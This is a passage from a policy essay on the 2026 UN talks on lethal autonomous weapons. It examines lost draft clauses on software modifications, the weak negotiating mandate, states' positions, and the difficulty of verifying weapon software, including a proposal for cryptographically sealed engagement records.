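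Under one clause of this GGE on LAWS draft, states should ensure that a weapon can't "significantly" change its own mission parameters unless a person intervenes. The clause named real-time machine learning as one way this might happen. The draft didn't define mission parameters, but they presumably include the search area, the time limit and the permitted types of target. A munition could not extend its own search from 3 hours to 5. It is less clear whether it could change how it identifies tanks, because its target setting would still be "tanks" even if it started attacking tractors. The clause also covered only changes the weapon makes itself, so it would not have applied to the supplier's new model.

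*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports an objection to the word "significantly" in this clause, raised when the chair consulted observers online on 28 January. The word implies that a weapon may make smaller changes to its own mission, and the draft did not explain who decides what is small. Changes that each look insignificant can also add up. A reusable drone that widened its own search area by 2% after each mission would double it in 35 missions.

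Deleting the word would cause a different problem, because a drone that flies around a hill has changed its planned route, and few armies would want a person to approve every detour. Türkiye later stated for the record that it understood the clause to allow autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within parameters a person had already authorised. That suggests a clearer rule, under which the weapon could adjust anything within limits that people had set but could never change those limits.

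Under a separate clause, states should review any modification, including those that people make, that has a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. This clause could have led to a review of the new model in the tractor case, but only if somebody had measured the model's effect on tractors before deciding whether to review it.

The remaining measures concerned the weapon's operation:

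- Deactivation. States should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "or", a munition with a 40-minute timer and no abort button would comply.
- Scale. States should ensure that users can adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The draft gave no figures.
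- Perimeter. States should limit a weapon to a "defined perimeter" and to military objects. A whole province has a defined perimeter.

None of these clauses restricted who could loosen a limit after lawyers had approved it, or required anyone to retest the stop switch after an update.

The draft also had a stronger provision, which did not mention software, prohibiting the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. A commander who launches a munition with an untested new model would have trouble showing that they could anticipate its effects. The ICRC (2026) argued in August that this prohibition, together with requirements for predictability and traceability in a later draft, put into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks.

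### What survived in September 2026

The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September. Much of the public evidence about it comes from unofficial transcripts that the UN makes with speech-recognition software. In these, "LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapon systems) sometimes appears as "loss". The speakers' general positions are clear enough, but exact wording and paragraph numbers may be wrong.

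By 2 September, delegations were arguing about whether the text should cover the review of modified weapons. The transcript for that day, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), shows that some wanted to delete the clause or merge it with the one on new weapons. Ukraine disagreed, calling the clause an important safeguard against misuse of technology, even though Ukrainian teams retrain models within days and would have had to follow the rule. Spain, Peru and Panama also wanted to keep the clause. Others objected to the word "substantial", which had replaced "significant" as the test for which modifications needed review. The United Kingdom proposed "material", which it said was more familiar to people who conduct legal reviews.

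The next morning the chair circulated a revised draft that used "material" throughout. He explained that words such as "substantially" were ambiguous. He also removed a paragraph that had asked states not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Switzerland warned that further cuts could jeopardize the whole package.

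More cuts followed. The session ran into the early hours of 5 September but officially ended on the 4th, because the chair had proposed to "stop the clock". The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records diplomats' reactions at a preparatory meeting for the review conference the following week. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had gone. France listed elements that were missing from the adopted report and needed more work, including legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. The United States said the group had run out of time to agree "when and how modifications of the systems should be reviewed".

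| Clause in the December 2025 draft | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Review of significant modifications | Absent from the adopted report, according to France |
| No significant change to mission parameters by the system itself | Absent from the adopted report, according to France |
| Timely deactivation, limits on scale, defined perimeter | Not on France's list of missing elements, though Panama regretted the loss of some practical guidance on human control |
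| Legal review of new weapons | Still in the text hours before adoption |
| No use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Still in the text hours before adoption |

The states seem to have dropped the clause on mission parameters very late. A United Nations transcript records Türkiye still interpreting paragraph 36(d), which mentioned those parameters, hours before the adoption. Either the states removed the clause that night, or they left wording so weak that France didn't count it as a limit.

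If France is right, the report that states adopted has no specific rule about changing an autonomous weapon's decision logic after approval. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) confirms that the report requires human control and judgement for compliance with the law. The report also restricts systems that can't comply. The chair added that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects. A lawyer could argue from these general rules that an army must test and review an update, but an opponent could answer that states considered an explicit rule and left it out.

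The report also lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Some delegations had objected that these terms had no settled meaning in humanitarian law. The UK explained "traceable" as being able to reconstruct where a system's data came from and how it reached a decision, and suggested keeping only "explainability". Traceability is probably more useful for a weapon that receives regular updates, because without it investigators may never find out which version fired.

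Utrecht University's delegation had proposed a way to keep the idea if the word proved unacceptable. States would commit to retaining records, such as operational logs, that were good enough for them to review how a weapon had functioned, but they would not have to show those records to anyone else.

### The two-year mandate of November

The group could only recommend that the CCW's review conference endorse the adopted report, which was not a treaty, and decide what to do next. In October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed that states negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of two years. Seven states had asked for 25 days of talks and a draft in 2027. As evidence of broad support for international controls, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) cites a resolution that 163 countries voted for on 29 October.

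The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. Løvold, whose newsletter favours a treaty, describes how the proposal grew weaker during the final night. Supporters of a treaty gave up a "framework protocol", then a "protocol", then an instrument that would presumably become a protocol. At about two in the morning, the text still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

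The expert group now has a mandate to draft an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028. According to JURIST, a legal news service, states will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Any state that dislikes it therefore has two chances to block it, during the drafting and when states decide its legal force.

For adjustable weapons, the removal of "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter more than the change of verb, because a rule that a weapon must not change its own limits is a restriction. A text that only explained existing law could call on armies to consider software changes but might not forbid any. States can still add restrictions to the instrument if they all agree.

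### What states want

Support for binding rules grew quickly during 2026. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reported that the number of states in favour of negotiations had risen from over 40 to over 70 by March. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties (about 55%). In November, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots used a looser measure and counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

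The seven states that wanted a treaty in 2027 were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Austria argued that another round of discussion without a clear aim would not settle the open issues. Panama suggested that the group should meet for no more than five days if it only repeated its old mandate.

Other European governments were more flexible. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument within the CCW but would accept a mix of binding and political commitments. It later defended the November compromise as a "significant step forward". France could have supported negotiations but would accept a weaker mandate that every state could join. The United Kingdom stressed broad support and the need for legal, military and technical experts.

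The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. In September it called for a multi-year mandate, with subgroups for particular legal or technical problems and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. It said the review of modifications was one of the topics that needed more time. France also wants to work on this topic, so the lost clause could still return, although the United States would probably favour advice over an obligation.

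Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It says that existing law is enough, that autonomous weapons can reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Under that approach, a state could count a commander's approval of a month's updates as human control. India wanted further deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. Türkiye opposed any step towards a binding instrument.

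China supported continuing to develop rules within the CCW but asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. Since any one state can block consensus, this position allowed China to support regulation without committing to a particular rule. China's own criterion could still be useful in the next round, because China has called uncontrolled evolution a mark of an unacceptable weapon and would find it awkward to oppose a limit on weapons that change their own missions.

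The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes the reluctant countries as the ones with the technology. A treaty without them would therefore leave out some of the armies most likely to use such weapons.

The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules must now pursue them elsewhere, as they did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. South Africa, South Korea and India warned in September against splitting the work between forums. Their concern is reasonable if the CCW eventually produces a protocol. If it doesn't, a smaller treaty would at least bind the states that joined and could give the others a model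 for reviewing software changes.

### Software can change after an inspection

Even if states agreed that no autonomous weapon may change its own limits and that lawyers must review every material update, an inspector would have trouble finding out whether an army complied.

Inspectors can count missile launchers because launchers are large, take months to build and are hard to hide. Software has none of these properties. If a recognition model is a 500-megabyte file and a cable carries 100 megabytes a second, loading a new one takes 5 seconds. Copying it to 500 munitions one after another would take about 42 minutes. An army could show inspectors the approved version in the morning and load another in the afternoon without changing how the munitions look.

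The inspector would also have to know what the weapon could do under every setting. The chair said on 4 September that the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A drone that waits for an operator's approval might attack without it after someone changes one line in a settings file. An inspector can't tell from the airframe whether a drone could be changed in this way, and the operator's screen shows only the current setting.

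Inspectors could read the digital fingerprint of each munition's software. But the army that owns the munition also controls the chip that reports the fingerprint, and could program it to report the approved one whatever software is installed. A chip from a neutral organisation would be harder to fake, but few armies would accept a foreign component that might reveal a weapon's position or switch it off.

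States also have military reasons to refuse access to the software. An enemy who obtained the model could search for a paint pattern that would cause it to classify a tank as a bus. Türkiye stated that nothing in the September report should require a state to share source code or training data. Other states' armies would probably take the same view even if they supported a treaty.

### Sealed engagement records

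*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), written by the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposes a way to check compliance with a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but allow remotely controlled ones. A state accused of using a banned weapon would need to show that a person had ordered the attack, so compliance could be checked without opening every weapon.

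For each engagement, the state would store a record that included what the operator saw and what command they gave. A program would turn the record into a short code called a cryptographic hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a false record that matches an existing code. The state would keep the record secret and give only the code to the treaty organisation.

If another state later claims that a machine chose the target, investigators can ask for the record, recalculate its code and compare the result with the code on file. A match shows that nobody has altered the record since the state filed the code. The code reveals almost nothing about the attack, provided the record also contains a long random number. Without that number, an outsider could guess the contents of a very simple record and check each guess by calculating its code.

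For weapons with adjustable decision logic, the record would also have to include the fingerprint of the model, threshold and rules in use. The state could also file a code for each version when its lawyers approved it, along with the test results they saw. After the strike on the tractor, investigators could ask for both records. If the version used in the strike had no matching approval, or was approved only afterward, they would have found a breach without searching an arms depot.

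If a treaty allowed an autonomous weapon under certain limits, the record of an attack would need to include the activation order, the limits in force, and the sensor data that led to the attack. It could not include a human command for each target, because nobody would have given one. A munition that destroys itself could not send its sensor data while jammed, so its record would be incomplete.

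The seal shows that a record has not changed since the state lodged the code, but not that it was true to begin with. An army could program its computers to add a fictitious operator's approval to the record of every attack before calculating the code. A short deadline would make it harder to invent a convincing record by hand, but software could do it in seconds. Investigators would need other evidence, such as radio intercepts, staff rosters or testimony from the supposed operator.

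An army could also leave an engagement out of its records. Investigators might notice if a strike left wreckage and no code matched its time and place, but on a crowded battlefield both sides may deny firing the weapon. Even a genuine record of human approval doesn't show how carefully the person judged the target.

Checking sealed records at random would make dishonesty riskier. Suppose 2% of a state's records concern attacks that broke the rules, and investigators can recognise a violation from its record. If they opened 150 records at random, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. But the state would have to reveal details of 150 attacks, including what its sensors can detect and how its operators work. Few governments would agree to this during a war, when most of the records would be created. Opening records only after a specific accusation would require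 a state to reveal less, but may leave most violations undiscovered.

The proposal is therefore much better at helping an honest state defend itself than at catching a determined cheat. It is still useful, because a state that followed the rules could show its records after a disputed strike instead of only denying wrongdoing, and a state that repeatedly refused to open its records would attract suspicion.

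### Rules without full verification

Some arms agreements work without inspections. In 1995 states added a protocol to the CCW that bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, and armies have largely complied even though nobody inspects them. But the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors either, and the Soviet Union secretly built a very large germ-weapons programme after signing it.

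One likely reason for the difference is that armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers, while fast software updates are far more valuable to them. If an enemy changed its camouflage every month, an army that skipped its legal reviews could field new models weeks before one that completed them. A state that expected others to cheat might skip its own reviews, and nobody outside could tell.

Still, armies have their own reasons to follow some of these rules. No commander wants a munition that extends its own search area, because it might fly into friendly troops. The Patriot incidents showed that a classification error can kill an ally's aircrew. An army that skips testing risks installing a model that misses tanks. But armies have less self-interest in preventing errors that kill foreign civilians. An army may consider a model an improvement if it finds more tanks, even if it also attacks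 more tractors. A treaty would therefore add the most where foreign civilians are at risk.

Drafters could rely more on rules whose violation leaves physical evidence. Soldiers often recover enemy drones that crash or fail to explode. A recovered munition can show whether it has a radio receiver for an abort command, whether its stop switch is separate from its main computer, and how long its battery lasts. It is much harder to learn from the wreck whether lawyers approved its software. So a requirement for a separate stop switch would be easier to enforce than the lost clause on reviewing modifications, but wouldn't replace that clause.

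An unverified treaty can also have effects inside a country. A government that accepts a duty to review updates can write that duty into its military manuals and supplier contracts. Its auditors can then ask for the reviews, and its courts may be able to punish officers who falsify them. None of this requires showing source code to a rival, but it does require independent domestic officials. A government that has weakened its testing office may not give domestic treaty inspectors much power either.

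The people who maintain and use the weapons may be the witnesses a state finds hardest to control. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender's thresholds came from soldiers. They also said they were told to find more targets, which an inspection of the program's servers years later could not have revealed. A treaty could require states to protect soldiers and engineers who report an unreviewed update, so that a government could hide one only if everyone who had helped install it stayed silent.
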